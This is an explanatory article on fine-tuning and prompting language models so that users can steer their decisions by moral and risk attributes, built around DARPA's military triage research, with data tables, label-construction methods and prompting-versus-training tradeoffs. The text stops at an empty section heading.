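# Fine-tuning language models to be steerable by moral and risk attributes

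## What it means to steer a model's decisions by moral and risk attributes

A language model is steerable by moral and risk attributes if it makes different choices when its user asks it to weigh fairness, moral merit or the danger of a bad outcome more or less heavily. A well-written prompt can achieve some of this. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, is meant to build the ability into the model, so that one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can serve people with different values. The idea draws on research into language models that can take up many points of view on request, and into military medical triage, the sorting of casualties when there is too little time, staff or equipment to treat everyone at once.

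In one triage case, a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief has the more serious injuries, and the medic must decide whom to treat first. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave this case to Mistral-7B, a small open language model. With no instruction about values, the model chose the thief and cited the severity of the injuries. When instructed to reward moral deservingness, it chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, because that person had more "moral merit". The opposite instruction tells the model to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct, and urgency here favors the thief. Medical knowledge does not determine whom to treat first, since two competent medics can agree on every fact about the injuries and still choose different people.

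### Attributes, target values and default behavior

Those two medics differ in an attribute, a value or disposition that varies between decision-makers. The term comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, which funded the triage work. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, defines attributes as characteristics that indicate which outcomes a person prefers or how the person makes decisions. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) more plainly describes an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. It also states that no canonical set of attributes exists.

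The target value is the level of an attribute that the user asks the model to show. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels, high and low. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers from 0 to 1 and sets several attributes at once. Six moral attributes with seven levels each give 117,649 possible targets. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also treats the intensity of a value, in addition to its direction, as something to control.

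Default behavior is what the model does when nobody gives it a target value, and it is rarely neutral. In the thief case, Mistral's default answer was the one that matches low moral desert. Across their dataset, Hu and colleagues found that without steering, Falcon-7B, another small open model, picked the option labeled "high" about 61% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 split almost evenly. A model that splits evenly overall can still lean strongly toward the high option on one attribute and the low option on another.

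The dataset that Hu and colleagues built has 62 triage scenarios, which cognitive scientists wrote to bring out six attributes:

| Attribute | Scenarios | A high target asks the model to | A low target asks the model to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Stick to the rule, even at a cost in time or effort | Make exceptions where the rule fits badly or leads to a worse outcome |
| Fairness | 6 | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or prior actions | Favor friends, members of one's own group or people of high status |
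| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefer a narrow range of outcomes, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | Take the riskier course in the hope of a better outcome |
| Continuing care | 12 | Keep time and supplies with the current patient | Move them to new patients if that may do more good |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favor patients with more moral merit, such as those hurt while helping others | Go by urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct |
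| Utilitarianism | 21 | Seek the best net outcome for the group, even by rationing care | Let personal feelings, or values such as kindness and loyalty, decide |

Some of these attributes overlap or conflict. High fairness means ignoring a patient's prior actions, while moral desert consists largely in weighing them, so a user who asks for high levels of both is asking for incompatible things. The team's low-fairness instruction includes favoring people who were virtuous or innocent when they were hurt, which in the thief case means choosing the same person as high moral desert would. In another scenario, an ambulance with room for one patient already holds an armed robber when the crew learns that the shop clerk the robber shot is in equally serious condition. Taking the clerk instead counts as low continuing care, but a medic who cares about moral desert would make the same swap, so the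 choice alone doesn't show which attribute the medic acted on.

Risk aversion also needs care, because the label can depend on which outcome is considered. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced helper faces six casualties. The medic can treat three well and leave three to the helper, or work through all six together with the helper and give each a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first plan as risk-averse. Suppose, for illustration, that good, moderate and poor chances of survival are 90%, 50% and 10%, and that each patient's survival is independent of the others'. Both plans then save three people on average, but the variance of the number saved is 0.54 under the first plan and 1.5 under the second. The label is therefore right for someone who counts total survivors. Someone who compares the patients' individual prospects would probably reverse it, because the first plan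 leaves three people with a poor chance. Hu and colleagues meant the labels to be obvious to people from the definitions, but this one isn't obvious until someone decides whether risk refers to the total number of survivors or to each patient's prospects.

### The In the Moment program

The triage papers come out of In the Moment (ITM), a program announced in March 2022 in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The program aims to build algorithms that decide as trusted people would in situations with no agreed right answer, and to measure how close they come. In the long term, it aims to delegate decisions to these algorithms, with no human in the loop at the moment of decision. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), the software company Kitware and the research institute Parallax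 Advanced Research build the decision-makers, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology characterize the people, and CACI runs the evaluation. A second phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, adds cybersecurity and targets that combine several attributes. The program's attributes have changed over time. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four: merit focus (how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation counts), affiliation focus (how much belonging to the medic's own unit counts), personal safety (how far the medic puts their own safety first under threat) and search or stay (whether to look for more casualties or keep treating the present ones).

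The program assumes that people will hand decisions to a machine that shares their priorities. The evidence so far is encouraging but mixed. In a study by McVay and colleagues, 64 military medical personnel preferred a decision-maker aligned to several attributes over an unaligned one in 85% of forced choices. But alignment correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with how much participants said they trusted a given decision-maker. British researchers ran related trials in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains merit focus with a dilemma almost identical to the thief case, whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first.

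Matt Turek, who then managed the program, wanted a setting that users can change because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next. By contrast, the developers of a self-driving car can fix its attitude to risk in advance, because the rules of the road stay the same from day to day. Turek was also wary of systems that rely mainly on training data, which DARPA quotes him as calling "notoriously brittle", and Kitware's published decision-makers use prompts and worked examples for steering. Most of the work on training a model to be steerable is in the second line of research.

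### Steerable pluralism

Ordinary alignment training, which aims to make a model helpful and harmless, tends to fit the model to an average of many people's preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that this treats disagreement between people as noise, and describes three ways a model could respect it instead. The thief case shows clearly how they differ.

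An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a public finds acceptable). It would set out the arguments for treating the thief and for treating the other person, and leave the choice to the medic. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70 of 100 medics would treat the thief, the model would choose the thief in about 70% of runs. A steerably pluralistic model is given an attribute along with the question, and its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. If it is told to weigh moral desert heavily, it should always choose to treat the person who tried to stop the thief.

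Each of these suits a different task. Setting out all the arguments suits advice, but it needs a long answer and doesn't produce a decision. Matching a population suits simulating opinion surveys, but a medic has little use for an assistant whose choice of patient depends on chance, and Sorensen and colleagues say such randomness is undesirable where behavior needs tight control. Steerable pluralism suits delegated decisions, where one person's priorities are supposed to determine the choice. It is also directly linked to triage, since ITM helped fund Sorensen and colleagues' paper and Kitware's team adopted the term for its own models.

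One difficulty with steerability is that someone has to decide which attributes users may set. Broadly defined attributes can encourage stereotypes, especially when the target is a group of people. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses such targets and examines whether a model given a persona produces answers consistent with the persona's group. Numerical targets also presuppose that values can be traded off against each other, which many philosophers deny.

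The word "faithfully" also matters in the definition, because a model could learn to pick the option that sounds virtuous without weighing anything. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions with the processes that produced them. In one domain, it found models with similar accuracy whose processes matched the intended policy to very different degrees. A correct choice is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the intended value guided the decision.

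### The training vocabulary

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while a prompt changes only its input text. The simplest kind of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, making each answer more probable. To teach moral desert this way, one might supply the thief scenario with the target "high" and the answer "treat the person who tried to stop the thief", then the same scenario with the target "low" and the answer "treat the thief". Making the output depend on an extra input, here the target, is called conditioning.

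Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model what to do but gives no explicit examples of what to avoid. A preference pair shows both by giving a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while a term in its formula discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. For a steerable model, the interesting pairs are reversed pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers swap when the target changes from high to low.

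In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores answers with a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning on labeled choices needs a reward model. With labeled choices, a simple check can supply the score. In *MoralReason* (2025), for example, the reward depends on whether the model's action matches the one labeled with the intended moral framework.

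All of these methods can update either every weight in the model or only a small added part, called an adapter. In a common form of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts small extra matrices. This can take very little compute. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 900 examples, and reports that reproducing all of them takes a few hours on a single A100, a data-center chip. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports 1,500 to 2,000 A100 hours for its experiments, which include reinforcement learning. The two projects differ in much besides the training method, so these figures give only a rough idea of the range.

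### Three things called steerable

Researchers describe quite different setups as steering or aligning a model to a value, and a good result in one may be weak evidence about another.

In the strictest arrangement, one model uses the same weights for every user, and the target is included with the question. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* trains models toward this goal by fine-tuning on written reasoning and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked best. The gains depended on labeled data from the same domain as the test.

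A second arrangement gives each target its own adapter. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used DPO to train one adapter for each of a list of basic human values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, all on the same frozen model. Users switch adapters to change the value. This is manageable for a short list but would be impractical for the 117,649 targets of Adams and colleagues, where every combination of levels would need its own adapter. One adapter can also learn many targets. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), each adapter learned 100 different characters. An adapter stores what training has changed, and a model with a setting can use one too.

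Other models are trained to a single fixed value. *MoralReason* produced a utilitarian model and a separate deontological one (deontology judges acts by duties and rules rather than results). *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used SFT to give GPT-4o either self-interested or moral preferences taken from economic theory. Such work shows that training can instill a value, sometimes from modest data, but not that a user can turn the value down again. In *MoralReason*, training also suppressed agreement with the other frameworks, which was a success there but would be a failure in a model meant to switch between them. Turek's complaint about developers choosing attitudes to risk in advance also applies to fixed values.

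The arrangements also differ in how they affect default behavior. Detaching a single-value adapter restores the original model. In a model with a setting, default behavior may change, because training it to respond to "high" and "low" alters weights the model also uses when the user asks for neither. If those changes are in an adapter, detaching it restores the original model but also removes the steering.

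## Deciding whether to train a model or only to prompt it

Prompting is easy to undo because the default behavior returns as soon as the user deletes the instruction. Fine-tuning has to steer noticeably better than a prompt to justify its cost and risks. How much better it steers depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and how many answers the model may give before one counts as its decision.

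### The first baseline on the triage scenarios

Hu and colleagues set the first baseline in 2024, using their 62 triage scenarios and four small open models that are now well out of date. For each attribute, they wrote a definition and a description of its high or low level, and put both in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They measured alignment accuracy, the share of decisions in which the model picks the option labeled with the target value.

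They also tried a version with repeated sampling, in which the model answers five times under the prompt for the target and five times under the prompt for the opposite target. Each answer in the first group counts for the option it picks, and each in the second counts against the option it picks. The table gives alignment accuracy in percent, first on high targets and then on low ones.

| Model | No target | One prompt | Prompt with repeated sampling |
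|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

On low targets, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 50.6% to 76.1% with a prompt and to 86.4% with repeated sampling. The second gain came from also sampling answers under the opposite prompt and subtracting them, since five answers under the target's own prompt gave 75.8%, no better than one answer. For example, if a model leans toward the low option, it might pick the high option in two of five answers under the high prompt and in none under the low prompt. A majority vote would then pick the low option whatever the target. With subtraction, the high option scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the low option 3 − 5 = −2 for a high target, so the method picks the high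 option. Subtraction cancels the model's default lean and leaves only its response to the instruction. It also turns a slight response into a complete switch, which suits a target that is simply high or low but not one on a scale.

The averages are rough because they weight each attribute equally, however few scenarios it has. In any one run, a single protocol-focus scenario moves the average by 5.6 points, while a utilitarianism scenario moves it by 0.8. This can't explain a gain of 30 points, but it means that a gap of three or four points between two methods tells us little. Hu and colleagues chose prompting because medical triage had too little alignment data. They named fine-tuning with small adapters as something to explore, but did not compare prompting with training.

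### Larger models and better procedures

Newer models are still not easy to steer by prompting. Ravichandran and colleagues ran the same scenarios in 2025 with one prompted answer each. A model that gives the same answer whatever the target scores about 50%, because that answer is right for one target and wrong for its opposite. Mistral-7B averaged 75.0%, Llama 3.1 8B 65.7%, Qwen2.5 32B 75.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 74.1%.

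In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) revised the scenarios, citing frequent alignment errors in the originals, and expanded them to 200. Without a target, larger models picked the high option more often: 61% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 82% for Qwen2.5-14B and 85.5% for GPT-4o. When prompted with the target, GPT-4o scored 88% on high targets and 22% on low ones. The 88% is weak evidence of steering, because GPT-4o picked the high option nearly as often with no instruction. On low targets, the instruction raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 22%.

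A better prompting procedure helped much more than a larger model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised low-target accuracy to almost 50%. DecisionFlow has the model list the relevant factors, weight them according to the target and score each option before choosing. Without any training, it reached 90.5% on high targets and 68% on low ones. About a third of the low-target decisions were still wrong, and Chen and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning as a possible next step.

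### Stated priorities in emergency triage

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models a graded target in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, dated July 28, 2026. The question was whether a patient should go to the emergency department at once, and the attribute was how bad it is to miss an emergency relative to making an unnecessary referral. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, *M* the loss from a miss and *U* the loss from an unnecessary referral, then the expected loss is *pM* for keeping the patient at home and (1 − *p*)*U* for referring. Referral has the lower expected loss when *p* exceeds *U*/(*U* + *M*). A user who considers a miss ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral should therefore refer at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%, and a user with the reverse priority should refer only above about 91%.

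This gives a precise test of steering. Without mentioning costs, the researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency in 1,248 case variants built from clinician-written vignettes. In separate queries, they asked for a decision, either with no stated priority or with one of seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. They then calculated which ratio best explained the model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated, and compared it with the ratio in the prompt. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each, for a total of 18 configurations.

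GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely changed their decisions, however extreme the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but the ratios implied by those decisions covered a narrower range than the ratios in the prompts, especially at the extremes.

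Models also differ in how much they respond to prompts that name a value instead of a cost. *VALUEFLOW* prompted models to value or reject 32 values, slightly or strongly. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 moved far in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude-4 moved little, and stayed near their defaults even when strongly instructed to reject benevolence. Safety training could explain this, though neither study isolates the cause. Developers may intend their models to resist instructions to reject benevolence.

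The emergency cases also show why to find the fault before training. In an earlier test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught only about 48% of clear emergencies. More medical training would have addressed the smaller part of the problem, because GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, already ranked patients by urgency well. Telling it that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The lack of a stated priority doesn't explain all the missed emergencies, since the service also caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms.

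Yamin and colleagues describe another option that needs neither training nor a model that follows priorities. The model supplies only a probability, and ordinary software compares it with a threshold. A hospital can set the threshold from a modest sample of its own reviewed cases, which also compensates for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. This works when a decision depends only on one probability and how bad each of two possible errors would be, but not for the choice between the thief and the person who tried to stop the thief, because no probability settles how much moral merit should count.

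### What the In the Moment program built

For such choices, the program's decision-makers use a score for the attribute instead of a probability. In Kitware's account of the first phase, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, using a few worked examples in the prompt. Simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target. Any tendency the model has to favor one patient can still bias the ratings, but it doesn't directly affect the final selection.

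McVay and colleagues report that, in the program's evaluation, these aligned decision-makers matched their targets significantly better than unaligned baselines on all four single attributes. The advantage held for several pairs of attributes, and for real participants' targets on all four attributes at once. A poster by Kitware (2025) reports an average improvement of 31% in alignment score. That score compares the target with the average attribute level of the chosen options, so it can hide errors in single cases. For example, a system that picks the highest option half the time and the lowest the other half would get a perfect score on a target of 0.5.

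A baseline with no target is also easy to beat. Beating it shows that the steering works, but not whether a trained system would do better or worse than the prompted one. The program doesn't appear to have published a triage decision-maker fine-tuned to follow a target. Its published triage work relies on prompting and attribute prediction. The second phase, on cybersecurity, uses reinforcement-learning agents, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). But Kitware's *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* steers such agents while they run, without retraining them.

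Kaleido, from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), is the closest the triage work comes to a trained model. It was trained to predict which values bear on a situation and whether they support or oppose an action, not to make decisions for a given target. Ravichandran and colleagues used its predictions to choose between options, and the larger version averaged 82.6%, against 75.3% for their best prompted model. However, it scored 50% on fairness, no better than chance. Mistral-7B with repeated sampling had already averaged 82.7% on the same scenarios in 2024, so this specialized training has no clear advantage over good prompting.

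Evidence on training a model to decide therefore has to come from other domains. The nearest medical example is organ allocation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on 3,960 human choices between patients substantially improved their predictions of such choices. Before training, the models favored the lighter drinker less often than people did and never expressed indecision. Afterward, they favored the lighter drinker at a rate closer to people's and were often indecisive. However, the training fitted the models to one population and gave users no setting for adjusting the models' choices.

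### How training can weaken prompting

Training a model on one set of priorities can make it harder to steer toward others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt stated no perspective. As training continued, they also failed more often to take the other side when told to, even on topics that were not in the training data. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning from human feedback had the same two effects.

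In most of these failures, the model also could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Only a small share were outright refusals to follow the instruction. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models only to recognize which answer matched which view, the models regained much of their lost steerability, and their default behavior mostly stayed the same. This suggests a quick check before any training, in which a developer shows the model two options and asks which one expresses high moral desert. If it can't identify the right one, a clearer definition or a little recognition training may be enough. The results are also a reason not to train on high targets alone, which could leave a model less steerable than before.

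Instruction tuning may already have made general-purpose models less steerable. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as predicting one person's survey answers from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. The paper's remedy, supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of such tasks, usually produced models that matched the pretrained ones but did not surpass them. Some of the benefit of training for steerability may therefore come from restoring an ability that earlier training had weakened.

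### Choosing between prompting and training

For some users, the choice depends on whether they have access to the model's weights. Without it, they cannot train their own adapter, though some providers offer fine-tuning as a service. Dierking and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are not public. With such a service, the provider decides which training methods are available. Prompting and external thresholds need only the model's answers.

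The amount of labeled data is usually the next constraint. Sixty-two scenarios are enough for a rough test of a prompt, but three of the six attributes have eight or fewer, which is too few to split between training and testing. The kidney study used 3,960 decisions, and the ethical personas described earlier used 900 examples each. A developer with a few dozen cases should probably keep them for testing and rely on a prompt.

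Model size alone is a poor guide. The larger Llama 2 was easier to steer than the smaller one, but in the 2025 comparison a 7-billion-parameter model did as well as one ten times its size. Whether the model reasons before answering seems to matter at least as much. Training makes the most sense for a small model that has to answer quickly, such as one running on a medic's own device with no network connection. If a stronger model with reasoning can be used, it is worth testing that before training.

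A need for graded control strengthens the case for training only if prompts cannot cover the required range. Users can partly correct for a model that responds too weakly to prompts. If a prompt for 20:1 reliably produces decisions that fit 10:1, a user who wants 10:1 can ask for 20:1. This does not help a user who wants 100:1 when the most extreme prompt produces only 30:1. Intermediate levels also need their own tests. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), prompted GPT models and a classical AI model that does not use a language model matched risk-tolerance targets about equally well, but the classical model did slightly better on the moderate target.

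Another weakness of prompting is its reliance on a system prompt. Falcon-7B did not improve when Hu and colleagues put the target there, possibly because of how it encodes system messages. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that plain instructions steered a small Llama model about as well as direct changes to its internal activity, but the strength of their effect varied with the phrasing. Training can teach a model to respond to a short, fixed signal instead of a carefully worded definition. Every question must still include the signal, so training reduces the dependence on the prompt but doesn't eliminate it.

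Whether training or prompting costs less depends on how many decisions the system will make. Repeated sampling takes ten answers per decision, and step-by-step reasoning makes each answer longer. This becomes expensive in heavy use and may be too slow for a medic with a bleeding patient. A fine-tuned model might need only one short answer, but its developer pays for data and training at the start and has to repeat the training and safety tests whenever the underlying model changes.

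## Building training data from attribute-labelled choices

An ordinary fine-tuning example contains a question and a good answer. An example for a steerable model must also include the attribute and target value the user asked for, because the good answer depends on them. A complete training record therefore has five fields: the scenario, the attribute, the target value, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization needs both answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen one.

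### From one scenario to two records

Hu and colleagues describe a case with six casualties in which a medic either splits the patients with an inexperienced helper or treats all six alongside the helper. This case gives two such records.

| Field | Record for a high target | Record for a low target |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Six casualties, one medic, one inexperienced helper | The same |
| Attribute | Risk aversion | Risk aversion |
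| Target value | High | Low |
| Chosen answer | Divide the patients | Treat all six together |
| Rejected answer | Treat all six together | Divide the patients |

These records form a reversed pair, so a model can't get both right without using the target. If the developer kept only the record for the high target, the model could learn that "divide the patients" is the right answer to this question and ignore the target.

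The label depends on the patients' exact chances of survival, which Hu and colleagues describe only as high, moderate or low. With the illustrative figures used earlier (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1), both plans save three people on average, so the only basis for preferring one is an attitude to the spread of outcomes. If the patients' fates are independent, a patient with survival chance *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, which gives 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 for divided care and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 for joint care. Exactly three patients survive 59% of the time with divided care and 31% of the time with joint care. The chance that all six die is about 1 in 1,400 with divided care and 1 in 64 with joint care.

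If "moderate" means 0.6 instead, treating everyone together saves 3.6 people on average. The labels stay the same, but choosing the answer in the low-target record no longer requires any taste for risk, because a medic who wants the most survivors would choose it too. Stating the probabilities in the scenario would prevent this.

A record can also include written reasoning for the model to imitate. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* obtained some by asking GPT-4.1 Mini for reasoning and an answer. If the answer was correct, the researchers kept both. If not, they gave the model the correct answer and asked for a justification. This procedure doesn't check the reasoning itself. When Hu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 13B for high risk aversion in the six-casualty case, it correctly chose to divide the patients, but its justification was that treating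 everyone together would probably save fewer people. That justification concerns the average outcome rather than the spread of outcomes, but a filter that checks only answers would keep it as an example of risk-averse reasoning.

### Where the labels come from

In the triage dataset, the author of each scenario also assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The author builds each scenario around an attribute, so the labels stay close to its definition. But the work is slow, and the 62 scenarios and their answers total only about 9,000 words. The labels also record what a few researchers think an option expresses, which may differ from what medics with that attribute would do.

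Crowd workers can rate existing text instead. Adams and colleagues reused the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot answers. Three workers had annotated each answer with a moral rule of thumb, the moral values the rule involves, and whether the answer agrees with the rule. For each value, Adams and colleagues counted agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0. They added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1. Two agreements and one neutral rating, for example, give (2 + 3)/6, or 0.83. The resulting label has seven levels, so it suits graded targets better than a high-or-low label does.

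Surveys provide answers from real people. OpinionQA, a dataset based on Pew Research Center polls, pairs each question with a demographic group and uses the group's most common answer as the label. Because these labels describe groups, a developer can't use them directly to create a setting for fairness.

The Value Kaleidoscope dataset pairs a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with a moral consideration, such as the right to life and well-being. The label states whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it or does neither. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* calls the accompanying justifications human-written and uses them as reasoning to imitate. But according to the original Value Kaleidoscope paper, people wrote the situations, while GPT-4 generated the judgments and human annotators assessed their quality. The dataset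 does not include high and low levels of each value. Instead, the right answer changes when the developer swaps one value for another. For example, the right to life may support the theft, while respect for property opposes it. Training on this data can teach a model to switch between values, but not to give a single value less weight.

For risk, a formula can produce the labels. A utility function assigns a utility to each outcome, and the label is the option with the higher expected utility. Suppose the utility of a payoff is its square root. A coin flip for $100 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. A certain $40 has a utility of about 6.3, so the label is the certain $40. If the alternative is instead a certain $5, with a utility of about 2.2, the label is the coin flip. The developer can generate as many questions as needed and relabel them for a different target risk attitude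 by changing the function.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used six utility functions to label choices between randomly generated pairs of lotteries. They deliberately added noise to the labels to imitate people's inconsistency. If *U*<sub>R</sub> and *U*<sub>S</sub> are the expected utilities of the riskier and safer options, the label is the riskier one with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(*U*<sub>R</sub> − *U*<sub>S</sub>)</sup>), where β sets how sharply the choice responds to the difference. Labels are therefore almost random when the two expected utilities are nearly equal, and the option with the higher expected utility matches the label in only 94% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the utility function. A developer who wants a consistent model can instead always label the option with the higher expected utility.

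Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles labeled using a constant absolute risk aversion utility function. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared those training sets with a method that needs no labeled choices. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to a copy of the model, which acted as a teacher on 960 open-ended situations. The description replaces the labels, so any vagueness in it passes into the training.

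Language models can also write the scenarios. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* picks two values that tend to conflict and asks a model to write a situation in which they do, with a short answer for each side. Three other model runs then vote on which values each answer expresses and check that both answers are defensible. The researchers discard scenarios in which either answer does not clearly express its intended value. One scenario can provide training data for both values, because the chosen answer for one is the rejected answer for the other. The weakness is that GPT models both write and judge the text, so they may share blind spots. To support the method, the paper cites earlier work in which model labels agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators agreed with one another.

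The sources differ enormously in size.

| Source of labels | Dataset | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario authors | Triage scenarios of Hu and colleagues | 62 scenarios, or roughly 124 records |
| Crowd ratings | Moral Integrity Corpus, as adapted by Adams and colleagues | 296 scenarios for training and 336 for testing |
| Survey answers | OpinionQA | 1,498 questions, 91,000 question-group pairs |
| Value judgments | Value Kaleidoscope | 31,000 situations, 218,000 situation-value pairs |
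| Utility function | Low-stakes gambles of Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 worked answers, 600 preference pairs |
| Language models | *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | 1,501 scenarios, about 137 preference pairs for each of 19 values |

The figure of 124 assumes two options per scenario and one record for each target. A few scenarios have more options and could yield more pairs. For all of these datasets, the number of distinct situations is a better measure of size than the number of records. OpinionQA repeats each question for about 61 groups, and Value Kaleidoscope attaches about seven values to each situation. Value Kaleidoscope still has 500 times as many distinct situations as the triage dataset.

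A large general dataset can't replace the triage scenarios, because gains from this kind of training have depended on labeled data from the same domain as the test. A sensible compromise is to use a large general set to teach the model to follow a stated value, then a smaller triage set to teach it how that value applies to casualties. Synthetic scenarios are probably the cheapest way to enlarge the triage set, provided medics check a sample.

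### What a low target asks for

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers for a low target is correct only if a low target means the opposite of a high one. For moral desert, a low target means ignoring merit. Suppose a medic has two patients with equally serious injuries, a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief. A high target favors the second patient, but a medic who ignores merit has no reason to favor either. Swapping the answers still makes "treat the thief" the chosen answer for the low target, which teaches the model to favor the less deserving patient.

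Let *m* be how much more merit patient A has than patient B, and *u* how much more urgent A's injuries are. A decision-maker who gives merit weight *w* and urgency weight *v* treats A when *wm* + *vu* is positive. The weight *w* is large for a decision-maker with high moral desert and 0 for one who ignores merit. If the injuries are equally urgent, *u* is 0, and the thief is the better choice only if *w* is negative.

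"Low" means different things across the triage attributes. Low continuing care is closer to neutrality than to a dislike of current patients. But the instruction for low risk aversion calls for a "risk-seeking approach", and the one for low fairness calls for reasoning that reflects the decision-maker's prejudices, so both are opposites of the high setting. The reversed pair for the six casualties is therefore sound, but a user who is neutral about risk has no setting to choose. A model trained on all six attributes also has to learn separately what "low" means for each.

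A scale with a neutral midpoint solves most of this. In Adams and colleagues' labels, 0 means that an answer goes against a value, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means that it fully expresses the value. With such a scale for moral desert, a user who wants merit ignored could ask for 0.5. However, a score of 0.5 can mean either that no worker thought the value was relevant, or that one worker thought the answer agreed with the value and another thought it went against it. Keeping the three ratings alongside the total would show which of these happened.

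When the target is neutral, the developer still has to decide how to handle cases in which the patients differ only in merit. In preference training, the developer can leave these cases out, since neither answer is better. In supervised training, the developer can split the chosen answers evenly between the two patients or base them on an unrelated rule, such as treating whoever arrived first. One of Zhang and colleagues' training sets is a precedent for teaching indifference, since 300 of its 1,000 questions have two or three options exactly tied for best. Those ties concern money, so the approach may not carry over to moral merit.

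### Separating merit from urgency

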